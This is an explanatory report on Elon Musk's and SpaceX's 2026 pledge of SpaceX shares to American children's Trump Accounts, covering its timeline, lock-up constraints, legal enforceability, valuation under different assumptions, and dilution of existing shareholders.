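# Elon Musk's pledge of SpaceX shares to American children: cost, mechanics and timeline

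## The October 2026 announcement and its background

On 19 October 2026 Elon Musk, the chief executive of SpaceX, wrote on the social network X that he would give "one of my SpaceX shares to every kid in America" in the following year. SpaceX, which builds rockets, runs a satellite internet service and develops artificial intelligence, had first sold shares to the public four months earlier. By 8 December Musk's promise had grown to two shares per child, one from the company and one from Musk, to be deposited in Trump Accounts, the investment accounts that the US government has opened for children. No shares had been distributed by then. *Elon Musk urges parents to claim their kids' Trump Accounts* (Tronco, 2026) reports that Musk hoped to distribute the company's shares "within a week or so" and his own in June 2027.

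Musk posted the original pledge, two short sentences, just before 4 a.m. Eastern time on a Monday. The second sentence was "This will be the first of many." *Musk pledges 1 SpaceX share for every child in America* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that Musk did not say whether "kid" meant everyone under 18, and that he did not reply to X users who asked whether he meant all children in the country or only citizens. CBS News' *Elon Musk says he plans to gift a SpaceX share* reported that he also gave no method of distribution. The post did not mention any account or government programme, although CBS News' *SpaceX shares could reach kids' Trump Accounts in about a week* later described it as a pledge to seed each Trump Account. About 72 million people under 18 live in the United States, and reporters valued the gift at a little over $10 billion at that week's share price.

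### Anthropic's fund and Musk's reply

Musk was responding to an announcement made the day before, on 18 October, by Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic said it would commit 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to its stockholders' approval. The board may add a further 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. *Investing in the public benefit* (Anthropic, 2026) gives flexibility and scale as the reasons for the fund. Anthropic does most of its public-interest work inside the company, and a separate fund could also make large donations to nonprofits or "direct distributions to specific populations". The announcement uses the example of the labour market, where AI may create enormous value and still leave many workers insecure. Musk replied, "I recommend giving the shares directly to the public," and later added,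 "This is what I will be doing." In another October post, quoted in *Elon Musk vows a SpaceX share for 'all kids in America'* (Lin, 2026), he explained that shares are "stakes in the future economy" and that giving them "directly to the people is the way".

The two plans have more in common than this exchange suggests, since Anthropic had listed direct distributions as a possible use of its fund. They differ in who controls the shares. Anthropic's fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic chose that form over an ordinary charity so that it could move between different kinds of giving, and it ruled out spending the equity on lobbying or politics. It has yet to choose recipients, while Musk's plan settles that at the start and gives children in rich and poor families the same share. Adults get nothing directly from Musk's plan, so a worker who loses a job to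 AI, which was Anthropic's example, would benefit only through a son or daughter. Berkowitz put the potential value of Anthropic's fund at $100 billion or more, roughly ten times the value of Musk's October pledge.

Some reporters saw a motive that Musk had not stated. Rao (2026), in *Musk pledges SpaceX share giveaway to every US child*, called the pledge the latest attempt by the leaders of AI companies to win over a sceptical public. ABC News' *Musk pledges a share of his SpaceX company* (2026) cites a new poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly. In September Musk and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had themselves said that AI development needed to slow down. Musk's reply to Anthropic is on the record, but it is a guess that public opinion moved him to make the offer.

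### SpaceX as a listed company

A promise of one share per child would have been much harder to carry out, or even to price, a year earlier, because SpaceX was then a private company whose stock the public could not buy. SpaceX first sold shares to the public in its initial public offering in June 2026. *Breaking convention, SpaceX sets IPO price before roadshow* (Nusca, 2026) gives the terms as almost 556 million shares at $135 each, to raise $75 billion. Companies usually set the price after presenting to investors and gauging demand, but SpaceX set its price before those presentations began. The shares trade on the Nasdaq under the ticker SPCX, and their debut was set for 12 June.

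The stock peaked within days, and the rise made Musk the world's first trillionaire. On Friday 16 October, the last trading day before the pledge, the stock closed at $146.03, above the offering price but 35.3% below the peak. Musk's fortune had by then fallen below a trillion dollars.

According to Nusca, three-fifths of SpaceX's revenue comes from Starlink, its satellite internet network, and one-fifth each from its space and AI businesses. The AI business is Musk's company xAI, which merged into SpaceX in 2026 and is now called SpaceXAI. SpaceX planned to spend the proceeds of the offering on computing infrastructure for that unit, a larger Starlink network, its Starship rocket and missions to Mars. A child who receives a share will therefore own a small piece of an AI developer as well as a launch company, so Musk's phrase about the future economy has some basis.

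SpaceX has two classes of stock. Class A shares, which trade on the exchange and are the kind SpaceX is giving to children, carry one vote each. Class B shares, which Musk and other executives hold, carry ten. Using the company's latest quarterly filing, Lin counts about 8.25 billion Class A shares and 5.33 billion Class B shares as of 15 October, or 13.58 billion in all. Class B therefore makes up 39% of the shares and about 87% of the votes, and a single Class A share has one vote in roughly 61.6 billion.

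Musk owns roughly 45% of SpaceX and controls about 82% of its votes, by Lin's figures. Nusca, writing just before the offering, put the figures at 42% and more than 85%. In October, CBS News reported a stake of only 10.5%, citing the data firm FactSet. That would make sense if FactSet counted only Class A stock and left out Class B, where most of Musk's holding would then be. On any of these figures, Musk can give one share to each child and keep firm control of the company.

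### Trump Accounts

The shares are to reach children through Trump Accounts, which are also new. Congress created the accounts in the tax and spending law that President Donald Trump signed in 2025, and they opened on 4 July 2026. A Trump Account is a tax-deferred investment account that belongs to a child and is managed by a parent or guardian until the child turns 18. After that, it works broadly like a traditional individual retirement account, the standard American account for private retirement saving. A child must have a valid Social Security number and be under 18 at the end of the year in which the account begins.

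The federal government makes a single $1,000 deposit in the Trump Account of each US citizen born from 1 January 2025 to 31 December 2028. Older children can have an account but do not get this deposit. The White House's *Landmark Dell Gift Supercharges Trump Accounts for America's Kids* sets out who else may contribute. Parents, relatives, friends and employers can together contribute up to $5,000 a year per child. Charities and governments may give more than that if they give to every child in a "qualified class", such as all children born in a certain year or living in a certain state. This lets a donor reach millions of accounts at once without using up any family's allowance.

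The law also limits what the money can buy. Contributions must normally go into funds that track a broad index of US stocks, so the performance of any one company matters little. The funds may not use borrowed money to magnify their returns and may charge no more than 0.10% a year. Hoffman (2026), in *SpaceX No. 2 exec donates $320 million of stock to Trump Accounts*, explains that these limits are meant to protect children from wild swings in the market. A single company's stock can expose them to such swings, and SpaceX's fell by more than a third in four months. Gifts of individual stock became possible only because the Treasury made separate rules for them in temporary regulations issued in September 2026.

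Many children with money in the accounts already owned a little SpaceX stock through their funds. The Treasury had approved four funds by July, and at least two of them hold shares in every publicly traded company in the United States. These SpaceX holdings are tiny because a broad fund includes thousands of companies, but the pledged shares would be the largest or only holding in many children's accounts.

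At first families had to apply, and more than 6 million children had signed up before the launch. The Treasury then opened accounts for eligible children whose families had not applied. On 1 October it announced that it had finished, having added more than 60 million accounts. That brought the total to nearly 70 million, not far short of the number of minors in the country. Musk's post followed less than three weeks later. By then most children had an account, which gave a promise to "every kid in America" an obvious destination that it would have lacked in July. However, on 1 December the White House said that more than 27 million of the accounts held money, a little over $9 billion in total, which leaves some 40 million empty.

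### Earlier gifts to the accounts

Over two-thirds of that $9 billion came from Michael Dell, the founder of the computer company Dell, and his wife Susan. In December 2025, before the accounts opened, they committed $6.25 billion to them, or $250 each for 25 million children. To qualify, a child must be 10 or younger, live in a ZIP code where the median income is below $150,000 and, as Lin notes, have been born too early for the government's $1,000 deposit. The ZIP code rule is only a rough test of need, because $150,000 is a high ceiling and a prosperous family in a modest area can also qualify.

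The first large gift of stock came from Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president and chief operating officer, and her husband Robert. In early July 2026 they announced that they would give one SpaceX share from their own holdings to each of about 2 million children. Hoffman valued the gift at $320 million, at a price of $165 a share, and Trump put it at $325 million. By the time of Musk's post, the stock had fallen and the gift was worth less than $300 million.

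Shotwell's gift is for children aged 11 to 17, starting where the Dells' age range ends, who live in areas with lower household incomes. *Trump cheers Gwynne Shotwell* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes her as saying the gift comes "with a bit more emphasis" on children near the couple's home in central Texas. Nobody had explained at that point how the transfer would work. The Treasury had said only days before that the accounts could take donated stock, but it gave no details, and the law still required the accounts to hold index funds. Shotwell's first distribution is due in December 2026, the same month SpaceX hopes to begin its own.

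Musk's October pledge was far larger than either gift and had none of their conditions. Goswami (2026) wrote in *Musk to gift SpaceX shares to American children* that it would dwarf the Dells' gift but take only about 1% of Musk's SpaceX holdings. Shotwell is giving up about a fifth of the Class A shares that she owns or has the right to buy. She also owns Class B stock, so the two fractions are not exactly comparable, but she is clearly giving up a larger proportion of her holdings than Musk is.

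Trump had expected Musk to contribute. When a CNBC interviewer asked around the time of the July launch whether Musk would, the president replied, "Well, I think he will do that." Osmonbekov noted that Musk had not publicly confirmed anything at that point. Semafor, the news outlet for which Hoffman writes, had reported in June that White House officials were in talks with SpaceX about donating stock to the accounts. Anthropic's announcement therefore explains the day and wording of Musk's pledge better than it explains the idea, which the White House and SpaceX had been discussing for at least four months.

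## What was promised, and for which dates

The pledge took its present form over seven weeks, in Musk's posts on X and one SpaceX press release. The table lists these statements in order, with separate rows for the two donors on 25 November.

| Date (2026) | Donor | Promise | Recipients | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 October | Musk | One of his own shares, "the first of many" | "every kid in America" | 2027 |
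| 25 November | SpaceX | One newly issued Class A share | Every currently active Trump Account | December 2026 |
| 25 November | Musk | One of his own shares for each share the company gives | The same accounts; in his own post, every child in America | June 2027 |
| 26 November | Musk | Another share every year | "all kids in America" | No starting date |
| 6 December | SpaceX and Musk | Nothing new, only an update by Musk on timing | Not stated, but Musk urges parents to claim accounts | Company share "within a week or so"; Musk's share in June 2027 |

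### From one share to two

The October post committed nobody but Musk. He promised one share per child, out of his own holdings, at some point in 2027.

On 25 November, the day before Thanksgiving, SpaceX announced in a press release titled "SpaceX to Invest in the Next Generation of Americans" that it would contribute one newly issued Class A share to every currently active Trump Account, and that Musk would personally match the number of shares it gave. In a passage quoted by Tronco, SpaceX said it was doing so because it believed that "ownership of the company creating these systems should extend to the next generation". Musk then promised on X that "every child in America" would get two shares, one from SpaceX and one from him. According to Reuters' *Musk pledges two SpaceX shares for every American child* (2026), he wrote in a further post that the company's shares would go out the next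 month and his own when his lock-up expired in June.

Musk's own part of the pledge hardly changed between October and November. In October he promised one of his shares in 2027, and in November he specified June 2027. The second share comes from SpaceX, so the company's other owners help to pay for it, and the earlier delivery date applies only to that share. News reports mostly presented the November pledge as Musk doubling his offer, including Berkowitz's *Musk makes $18 billion SpaceX stock pledge for every kid in America* (2026) and CBS News' *Elon Musk and SpaceX pledge two shares per U.S. child* (2026).

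The recipients also changed, which may make the new promise smaller than the old one. "Every kid in America" meant about 72 million people. The press release covers only active accounts, a term SpaceX has not defined, and the size of Musk's match depends on the company's number. If SpaceX counted fewer than 36 million accounts as active, the two donors together would give fewer shares than Musk alone promised in October. Musk's posts still describe a gift to every child, which is not quite what the release describes.

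In November Musk had said that SpaceX shares would be transferred in December. By 6 December he was only "hoping" to send out "the first SpaceX shares" in about a week, or around 13 December. The word "first" may mean that SpaceX plans to work through the accounts in batches, though Musk did not say so. He was replying to Brad Gerstner, an investor who has campaigned for Trump Accounts and had just posted that parents had claimed 3 million accounts in seven days. Musk added, "Be sure to claim your child's account!" CBS News reported the post as saying that the shares "will hit" the accounts in about a week, which is firmer than what Musk wrote.

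### The lock-up

Both delivery dates follow from lock-up agreements that SpaceX and its shareholders made at the time of the June offering. In a lock-up, shareholders agree not to sell their stock for a set period, usually 180 days. The agreement is with the underwriters, the banks that sell the company's stock to the public, and they can waive it. *Elon Musk can't sell a single SpaceX share for a year* (Gerut, 2026) gives two reasons for lock-ups, citing the IPO adviser Lise Buyer. Insiders have to hold their stock through at least one earnings report, so they cannot sell to the public just before bad results. New investors can also see that the people who know the company best are keeping their shares. SpaceX had another reason, because it sold only 4% to 5% of its shares in the offering and a sudden release of the other 12.5 billion could have sharply lowered the price.

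According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus of 3 June, shareholders need written consent from Goldman Sachs, which acts for the underwriters, to sell, lend, pledge or otherwise transfer any shares. They also need consent to use options, swaps or short sales to pass the risk of owning the shares to somebody else, or to publicly announce an intention to do any of these things. A gift is a transfer, so it requires consent too unless an exception applies.

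The periods run from the date of the final prospectus. SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Filing of Final Prospectus* (2026) dates the Canadian version to 11 June 2026. A calendar published by the brokerage Webull, based on the final US prospectus, agrees with that date. It puts the 180th day on 8 December 2026 and the 366th on 12 June 2027. Musk's lock-up ends after the close of trading on the 366th day, but that is a Saturday, so the first business day on which he could transfer stock freely is Monday 14 June.

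#### Why Musk's lasts 366 days

The preliminary prospectus does not explain why Musk accepted twice the usual lock-up period. One likely reason is that he is a top executive, and companies often set stricter lock-ups for top executives (BNN Bloomberg, 2026). Another is the size of his holding, about 6.4 billion shares, which is roughly half of all the locked-up stock. Even a modest sale by Musk in the first year could have moved the price and alarmed other investors.

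Most other holders could sell in stages from August, with 15 release dates in all by Gerut's count. Musk can't sell any of his shares until his lock-up ends, when they all unlock at once. Several large investors have longer lock-ups, which end only after SpaceX reports its results for the second quarter of 2027, although they can sell portions from early that year.

#### Whether Musk could give the shares sooner

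The lock-up does have an exception for gifts. The preliminary prospectus allows shareholders to transfer stock as "bona fide gifts or charitable contributions" on three conditions:

- The donor must receive nothing of value in return.
- Each recipient must sign a lock-up agreement for the time that remains.
- Nobody may voluntarily announce the transfer. If the law requires a public filing, it must explain the circumstances and state that the recipient has agreed to the lock-up.

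The exception appears to cover Musk, since the restrictions name him among the shareholders and the passage on his 366 days refers back to them. On the same three conditions, that passage also lets him make certain other transfers, such as to relatives, to entities that qualified shareholders own and to some charitable trusts.

This is of little use for a gift to tens of millions of children. Musk would easily meet the first condition. The second would require a signed agreement for every account, and for many accounts no parent has yet come forward. The third conflicts with his public announcement of the gift on X. He could ask Goldman Sachs for a waiver, but nothing in his posts suggests that he has, and all of them since 25 November say his share will come after the lock-up. The ban on announcing an intention to transfer shares makes more sense if it covers only transfers that the lock-up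 would forbid. The lock-up would not forbid a gift after 12 June 2027, so the posts probably don't breach the ban.

#### The company's own lock-up

SpaceX made a similar promise to the underwriters on its own behalf, which probably explains why its share is not due until December. For 180 days it could not issue stock without Goldman Sachs's consent, except for the offering itself, employee stock plans, acquisitions and commercial partnerships. The listed exceptions do not include gifts. The News International's *Elon Musk promises free SpaceX shares for children through Trump Accounts* (2026) notes that Musk's post of 6 December came two days before this period ended. If SpaceX does distribute shares around 13 December, it will do so within days of the restriction ending.

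The preliminary terms also barred SpaceX from publicly disclosing an intention to issue stock during the 180 days, and the press release of 25 November came on day 167. Either Goldman Sachs consented, the final agreement was looser than the draft, or the parties read the clause as applying only to stock issued within the period. Only the underwriters could object, and they have little reason to, because the new shares would add only about 0.5% to SpaceX's stock and families generally cannot sell them for years under the Treasury's rules.

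### What binds the donors

When the lock-up ends, Musk will be free to give his shares away, but in general US law does not oblige him to. Contract law is mostly state law, and courts in nearly every state start from the rule that a promise is enforceable only if the other side gives or promises something in exchange, which lawyers call consideration. A promise to make a gift has no consideration, and the gift becomes binding only when the donor hands over the property, intending to give it, and the recipient accepts. A child will therefore generally have no legal right to a share until it arrives in the account, after which Musk cannot take it back.

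Under an exception called promissory estoppel, a court may enforce a promise if the person who made it should have expected others to rely on it, someone did so and was harmed, and only enforcement can avoid injustice. Musk clearly expects parents to act, since he has told them to claim their accounts. But a parent would have difficulty showing harm, because claiming an account takes little time, costs nothing and leaves the family with a useful account even if no share ever comes. A parent who spent money because of the pledge would have a better argument, but probably not for the share itself. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, and Texas courts generally limit such claimants to what their reliance cost them.

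Charities are in a somewhat stronger position because some courts, though many do not, enforce a pledge to a charity even if it cannot prove that it relied on the money. If Musk or SpaceX signed a pledge agreement with a charity that would pass the shares on to the children, the charity might be able to enforce it, but the children would still have no obvious claim of their own.

#### What a company's announcement adds

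A press release from a listed company carries more legal risk than a private person's promise, but the risk comes from securities law, which protects investors. Federal rules forbid false or misleading statements that would matter to someone buying or selling the stock. SpaceX could get into legal trouble if it announced the gift without meaning to carry it out, or hid a serious obstacle. Announcing the plan honestly and later dropping it would not normally be fraud. Federal law also gives companies some protection for statements about their plans if they include suitable warnings.

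The children could not use these rules either. Under the Supreme Court's 1975 decision in *Blue Chip Stamps v. Manor Drug Stores*, only people who bought or sold the security can sue for damages under the main federal anti-fraud rule, and a child waiting for a free share has done neither. Even investors would have to follow an unusual process, because SpaceX's bylaws require shareholders to bring securities claims in the Texas Business Court, or in arbitration if another court makes a final decision not to transfer a case there.

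Musk's posts can fall under the same law when they concern a company he runs. In 2018 he tweeted that he had "funding secured" to take Tesla private, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission sued him for fraud. He and Tesla each paid $20 million to settle, and he stepped down as Tesla's chairman. In 2023 a jury rejected a separate claim by investors. Both cases concerned the effect of his words on people who traded Tesla stock, and neither would help someone he had promised a gift.

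The release does have practical force. It commits the company in its own name and in specific terms, so SpaceX would embarrass itself publicly and have to explain itself to the market if it backed out. SpaceX can also keep its promise. Its charter authorises about 36 billion Class A shares, of which it has issued less than a quarter, and Texas law lets the board issue more without a shareholder vote. Stock exchange rules require a vote on some share issues, but only those that equal at least 20% of the existing stock. Musk's promise of a matching contribution is less secure. The release mentions it, but he has to make the transfer himself, and it is at least six months away.

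### Whether comparable gifts have arrived

The closest precedent, Michael and Susan Dell's gift to millions of children, is encouraging. The Dells announced it on X in December 2025, according to Fox Business' *White House unveils 'Trump accounts' for children with $6.25B Dell investment*, and appeared at the White House afterwards. Tronco reports that the full $6.25 billion reached the children's accounts within a year. But the Dells gave cash, so we can infer little from their success about how easily the system can handle individual shares.

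Gwynne Shotwell's gift of SpaceX shares, also due to start in December, will be a better test of that. As of 8 December, there was no report that her gift had begun or that SpaceX had made any transfer. The timing of her gift would make sense if her stock was under the 180-day lock-up, which ended that day, but the preliminary prospectus does not list which shareholders accepted the longer one.

Musk's own record is mixed. His best-known offer was to the World Food Programme, the United Nations food aid agency. In October 2021 its director, David Beasley, said that $6 billion from the very rich could help 42 million people close to famine. Musk replied on Twitter that if the agency could describe exactly how $6 billion would solve world hunger, he would sell Tesla stock "right now" and do it. He also wanted the accounts to be public. In mid-November the agency published a $6.6 billion plan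 with a breakdown of costs.

Musk did not fund the plan. Later that month he gave away about 5 million Tesla shares, then worth some $5.7 billion. A regulatory filing in February 2022 disclosed the gift to charity but did not name the recipient. A later tax filing showed that the stock had gone to his own charity, the Musk Foundation. Many people had wondered whether the agency had received it, because the amount was so close to Beasley's figure.

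Musk had set a condition, and the agency's plan would have fed people for a year rather than solved world hunger, so it would be unfair to call this a simple broken promise. The pledge to American children has no such condition, and it comes with dates and a corporate partner. But the hunger episode shows that Musk can make a spectacular public offer and then give stock of about the same value elsewhere.

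Two other offers ended better. In 2018 Musk promised on Twitter to pay for fixing the water in any house in Flint, Michigan, that had contamination above federal limits. His foundation gave about $480,000 for filtered drinking water in the city's schools, which was a real benefit but not the home repairs he had offered. In 2021 he and his foundation put up $100 million for a competition to remove carbon dioxide from the air. XPRIZE, a nonprofit that runs such contests, set the rules and announced the main winners in 2025. Three cases are too few to prove much, but Musk kept most closely to his word where another organisation ran the programme. That is mildly encouraging for the SpaceX pledge, because the shares are to go into accounts that the Treasury has already set up.

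### The promise of a share every year

Musk made the most open-ended statement on Thanksgiving, 26 November, when he promised to give "another share of SpaceX" each year to "all kids in America". This added a yearly schedule to the October phrase "the first of many" and made Musk the donor. According to Lin, neither Musk nor SpaceX has said how the yearly gift would work.

Musk has not said in which year the yearly gifts would start. "Another" suggests that they come on top of the two shares already promised, so the first might arrive in late 2027 or in 2028. He could also mean that his June 2027 share is the first in the series. He has not said whether "all kids" would again mean only children with active accounts, on what date each year a child would have to be under 18, or when the gifts would stop. The SpaceX release of 25 November covers only one company share and a match by Musk, so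 a single post is the only source for the yearly gift.

The answers make a large difference to families. If Musk kept the promise for two decades, a child born in 2027 could collect about 18 yearly shares before adulthood, while a 16-year-old today might get one or two. He has enough stock to do this. According to the preliminary prospectus, he has about 849 million Class A shares, enough to give 70 million children one share a year for 12 years. After that he could use his 5.6 billion Class B shares, though he has yet to earn some of these or buy them through options. Class B shares would normally become Class A shares when he gave them away.

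The accounts can accept single-company stock only under the Treasury's temporary regulations, so Musk could give shares to the accounts every year only while those rules, or similar permanent ones, remained in force.

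## What the gift is worth

Musk and SpaceX each promised a number of shares, and neither named a sum of money. Every dollar figure in the news is therefore an estimate, and anyone can reproduce it by multiplying three numbers:

value of the gift = number of recipients × shares for each recipient × price of one share

Only the number of shares per recipient is settled. It was one in October and has been two since November. The number of recipients depends on what SpaceX means by an active account, and the share price changes every trading day.

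### The October estimates

Most news organisations valued Musk's first pledge at between $10.5 billion and $10.8 billion. Berkowitz multiplied just over 72 million children by $146.03, the closing price on Friday 16 October, and got a little over $10.5 billion. Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk Says He’ll Gift SpaceX Shares to ‘Every Kid in America’* (2026), a Bloomberg story, gives the same result. Berkowitz also rounded this up to a "roughly $11 billion giveaway", while Burleigh (2026), in *Billionaire Elon Musk says he’ll give every kid in America shares*, put it at "over $10 billion".

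An Associated Press report carried by ABC News used the same share price but 73 million children, which gives $10.66 billion. Euronews' *Musk pledges SpaceX shares worth more than $10bn to US children* (2026) gives about $10.7 billion, probably the same result rounded up. Both head counts come from the Census Bureau; CBS News' *Elon Musk says he plans to give a SpaceX share* cites the bureau for the 73 million. The bureau revises its estimates every year, so the reporters may have used different years.

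At Friday's share price, neither count of children produces the highest of these estimates, Goswami's $10.8 billion, which would require about 74 million children. Goswami more likely used a later share price, because Musk posted before the market opened on Monday and Goswami's story was still changing that evening. ABC News' *Elon Musk vows to give a share of SpaceX stock* (2026) put a share at about $150 on Monday afternoon, and 72 million shares at $150 come to exactly $10.8 billion.

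The calculated estimates differ by less than 3% because they all assume that every person under 18 in the country will receive a share. That was a fair reading of "every kid in America", but it is a much less safe assumption for the November pledge.

### The value of two shares

SpaceX stock closed at $127.44 on 25 November, the day of the second announcement. At that price, each child's two shares are worth $254.88. Lin multiplied this by the nearly 70 million existing Trump Accounts and got nearly $18 billion. With exactly 70 million accounts, the total is $17.8 billion, half from SpaceX and half from Musk. Berkowitz again used 72 million minors and got $18.35 billion.

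The two totals differ by about $500 million, the value of two shares each for some 2 million children who are in the census estimate but have no account. Lin's method suits the current pledge better because SpaceX promised its shares to accounts.

The new pledge doubled the number of shares but was worth only about 75% more than the old one, because the stock had fallen by about 13% since October. Two shares for each of 72 million children would have been worth $21 billion at the October price. The lower price reduced that by $2.7 billion.

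### How much depends on who counts

SpaceX has not said that all 70 million accounts will qualify, so the table shows the value of the pledge for three illustrative numbers of accounts. SpaceX has not endorsed any of them. Seventy million is roughly the total number of accounts, and 27 million is roughly the number that held money on 1 December. Ten million is a round number for a stricter rule, such as one that admits only accounts a parent has claimed.

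| Accounts that qualify | Shares from both donors | Value at $127.44 | Effect of a $10 change in the share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 20 million | $2.5 billion | $0.2 billion |
| 27 million | 54 million | $6.9 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 70 million | 140 million | $17.8 billion | $1.4 billion |

The definition of an active account could therefore change the total sevenfold, but a child who qualifies gets $255 in every row. A strict definition would save the donors money only by leaving some children with nothing.

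It could also make the November pledge worth less than Musk's original offer. The two include the same number of shares at 36 million accounts, but each share has lost value since October, so they are equal in dollars at about 41 million accounts.

### The share price since June

SpaceX has been listed for only six months, and its share price has already varied widely. The table shows what the current pledge would be worth at some of the main prices, assuming 70 million accounts.

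| Date (2026) | Price of one share | Two shares | Two shares for 70 million accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| June offering | $135 | $270 | $18.9 billion |
| June peak | about $226 | about $452 | about $31.6 billion |
| 6 July | $165 | $330 | $23.1 billion |
| 16 October | $146.03 | $292 | $20.4 billion |
| 25 November | $127.44 | $255 | $17.8 billion |
| 4 December | about $132 | about $264 | about $18.5 billion |

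The peak of about $226 follows from the Associated Press report that the stock's October price of $146.03 was 35.3% below its high. Most of that fall happened quickly. *Elon Musk's SpaceX erases gains since red-hot debut on US stock market* (Combs, 2026) reports that the shares briefly dropped to $147.11 when the market opened on 23 June, eleven days after their debut. They had recovered to $165 by 6 July, when Gwynne Shotwell's gift became public.

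Nearly all of the 13% fall in SpaceX's share price between Musk's two announcements came in the four weeks before Thanksgiving, during what Berkowitz described as a broader sell-off in AI-linked stocks. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Class A Shares Decline 12.25% Over 30 Days to Nov. 27* (2026) gives a price of $145.23 for late October, almost the same as before the first pledge. The fall left the shares below the $135 that investors had paid in the offering.

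The shares have since recovered some of their losses. EconoTimes' *SPCX Pares Premarket Gain to 1.51% After Reaching $137.17* (2026) reports a 6% rise when the market reopened after Thanksgiving and a premarket price of $134 on Monday 7 December. That price was up 1.51%, which implies a close of about $132 the previous Friday. Moadel's *SpaceX Is Up 3% as Tesla Extends Its Slide* (2026) reports a 3% gain during trading on 8 December. Tesla, Musk's electric car company, was falling at the time because merger talks between the two companies had collapsed.

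Each $10 change in SpaceX's share price changes the gift by $20 per child, or $1.4 billion across 70 million accounts. The price often moves that much. The 6% rise after Thanksgiving added about $1.1 billion to the value of the pledge, although neither donor had promised anything more.

### Why the two shares will have different values

Musk and SpaceX promised shares, so the dollar value of their gift will depend on the market price on the day the shares arrive. Michael and Susan Dell knew the cost of their gift in advance because they pledged cash, $250 to each child. US gift tax rules also value listed stock on the day of the gift, generally at the midpoint between that day's highest and lowest prices. Any later rise or fall in the price is the child's gain or loss.

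Hoffman reported in July that Shotwell's gift was worth $320 million. At the 4 December share price, it was worth about $264 million, although Shotwell had not withdrawn any shares.

The company's share and Musk's share should arrive about six months apart, so they will almost certainly have different values. If SpaceX delivers its share at $132 and the stock falls to $100 by the time Musk delivers his, each child will have received shares worth $232 on the days they arrived, or $16.2 billion across 70 million accounts. If the stock rises to $160 instead, the figures will be $292 and $20.4 billion. The $100 and $160 prices are only examples, but the stock has moved much further than that since June. The value of the company's half may also vary between children if SpaceX delivers the shares in batches on different days.

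The value of Musk's share could also fall shortly before his lock-up ends if investors expect him to sell some of his other shares. SpaceX could also split its stock, as companies often do to lower the price per share. If it replaced every share with two, each new share would be worth about half as much, and Musk would have to give two to match what he promised in November.

All of these sums use the market price, the amount an investor who can sell immediately would receive. Children generally cannot sell donated stock for years. Appraisers usually value such shares below identical ones that trade freely, because the owner cannot sell if the price falls or they need the money. The gift is therefore worth somewhat less than $255 to a family, even if the donors give up the full market value.

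### The cost of a share every year

Musk's Thanksgiving promise of another share each year could eventually cost more than everything else he has pledged. If the price stayed at $127.44, giving one share to each of 70 million accounts would cost $8.9 billion a year, or about $89 billion over ten years. Two yearly gifts would equal the two-share pledge. Including all 72 million children, as his wording suggests, would raise the annual cost to $9.2 billion.

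The Korea Times' *Musk pledges two SpaceX shares for every US child* (2026), a Reuters report, puts Musk's net worth at around $824 billion, so the first yearly gift would take about 1.1% of it. Musk has done most of his giving through the Musk Foundation, which reportedly holds more than $14 billion, according to the same report. If it had to pay for the yearly shares from those assets, it could afford only one full round.

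The dollar cost would vary from year to year with the share price. One round for 70 million accounts would have cost $15.8 billion at the June peak, and would cost $7 billion at $100 a share. The number of shares needed is steadier, at about 70 million a year, or about 1.1% of the 6.42 billion that Musk held in June. A rising share price would therefore make the promise more expensive without using up his holding any faster.

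A child born in 2027 could collect about 18 yearly shares, worth about $2,300 at $127.44 each, which is more than twice the government's deposit for newborns. The $2,300 figure assumes that the share price stays the same for 18 years and that Musk keeps giving throughout, so it is not a forecast. A stock split is also quite likely in that time, and Musk has not said whether he would give more shares to make up for one.

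### Comparison with other money in the accounts

If all 70 million accounts qualify, the two-share pledge is the largest yet made to Trump Accounts. Lin described it as nearly triple the Dells' $6.25 billion. That total combines two donors' gifts, but Musk's half alone, at $8.9 billion, would still be about 40% larger than the Dells' gift. Corporate gifts have been far smaller. The chipmaker Micron, for example, committed $250 million, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX's Gwynne Shotwell pledges $320M in stock to Trump Accounts*.

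The SpaceX pledge could be larger than the Dells' gift because it may reach more children. Each child would get about $255 in stock, compared with $250 in cash from the Dells, and if the share price fell below $125, the Dells' gift would be worth more per child. At $127.44 a share, the two donors' combined SpaceX gift would exceed the Dells' only if at least 24.5 million accounts qualified. It would be about 10% larger with 27 million accounts and less than half the size with 10 million.

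The pledge is also very large compared with the little over $9 billion that the accounts held at the start of December. Two shares for all 70 million accounts would roughly triple that total. SpaceX stock would then make up about two-thirds of the money in Trump Accounts, if nothing else changed. With the company's share alone, it would make up about half.

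## Who pays for the shares

SpaceX will create the first of the two shares, and its existing shareholders, including Musk, will pay for it through dilution. Musk will provide the second from his own holdings. If all 70 million accounts qualify, Musk will bear a little under three-quarters of the roughly $17.8 billion cost, and SpaceX's other shareholders will bear a little over a quarter. Federal taxpayers may also bear some of it, depending on what the donors can deduct.

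### The company's share

A company can create new shares at almost no cost, so SpaceX needs no cash for its half of the gift. That suits its heavy spending plans. According to Michigan Public's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026), the company made $18.4 billion of capital investments in the second quarter of 2026, on revenue of $7.8 billion. Buying 70 million existing shares on the market for the children would have cost it another $8.9 billion.

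Existing owners still pay, because the gift divides the same business among more shares. Issuing stock does not normally make owners poorer, since the company gets something of similar value in exchange. SpaceX raised about $86 billion from the shares it sold in June, Gerut reports, and days later exercised an option to buy Cursor, an AI coding startup, for $60 billion in stock. But the children will pay nothing for their shares, so the result for the owners is the same as if SpaceX had sold 70 million new shares at the market price and given the children the money.

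#### How large the dilution is

SpaceX had 13.58 billion shares in mid-October, counting both classes. The dilution follows from a simple formula:

fall in each owner's stake = new shares ÷ (existing shares + new shares)

Issuing 70 million new shares would dilute existing shareholders by about 0.5% (70 million ÷ 13.65 billion). An investor who owned 1% of SpaceX would own 0.995% afterwards.

The effect on voting power is smaller because each Class B share carries ten votes. The existing shares carry about 61.6 billion votes, and adding 70 million would reduce each owner's voting power by about 0.1%. Lin reached the same two percentages, assuming no other change in the share count.

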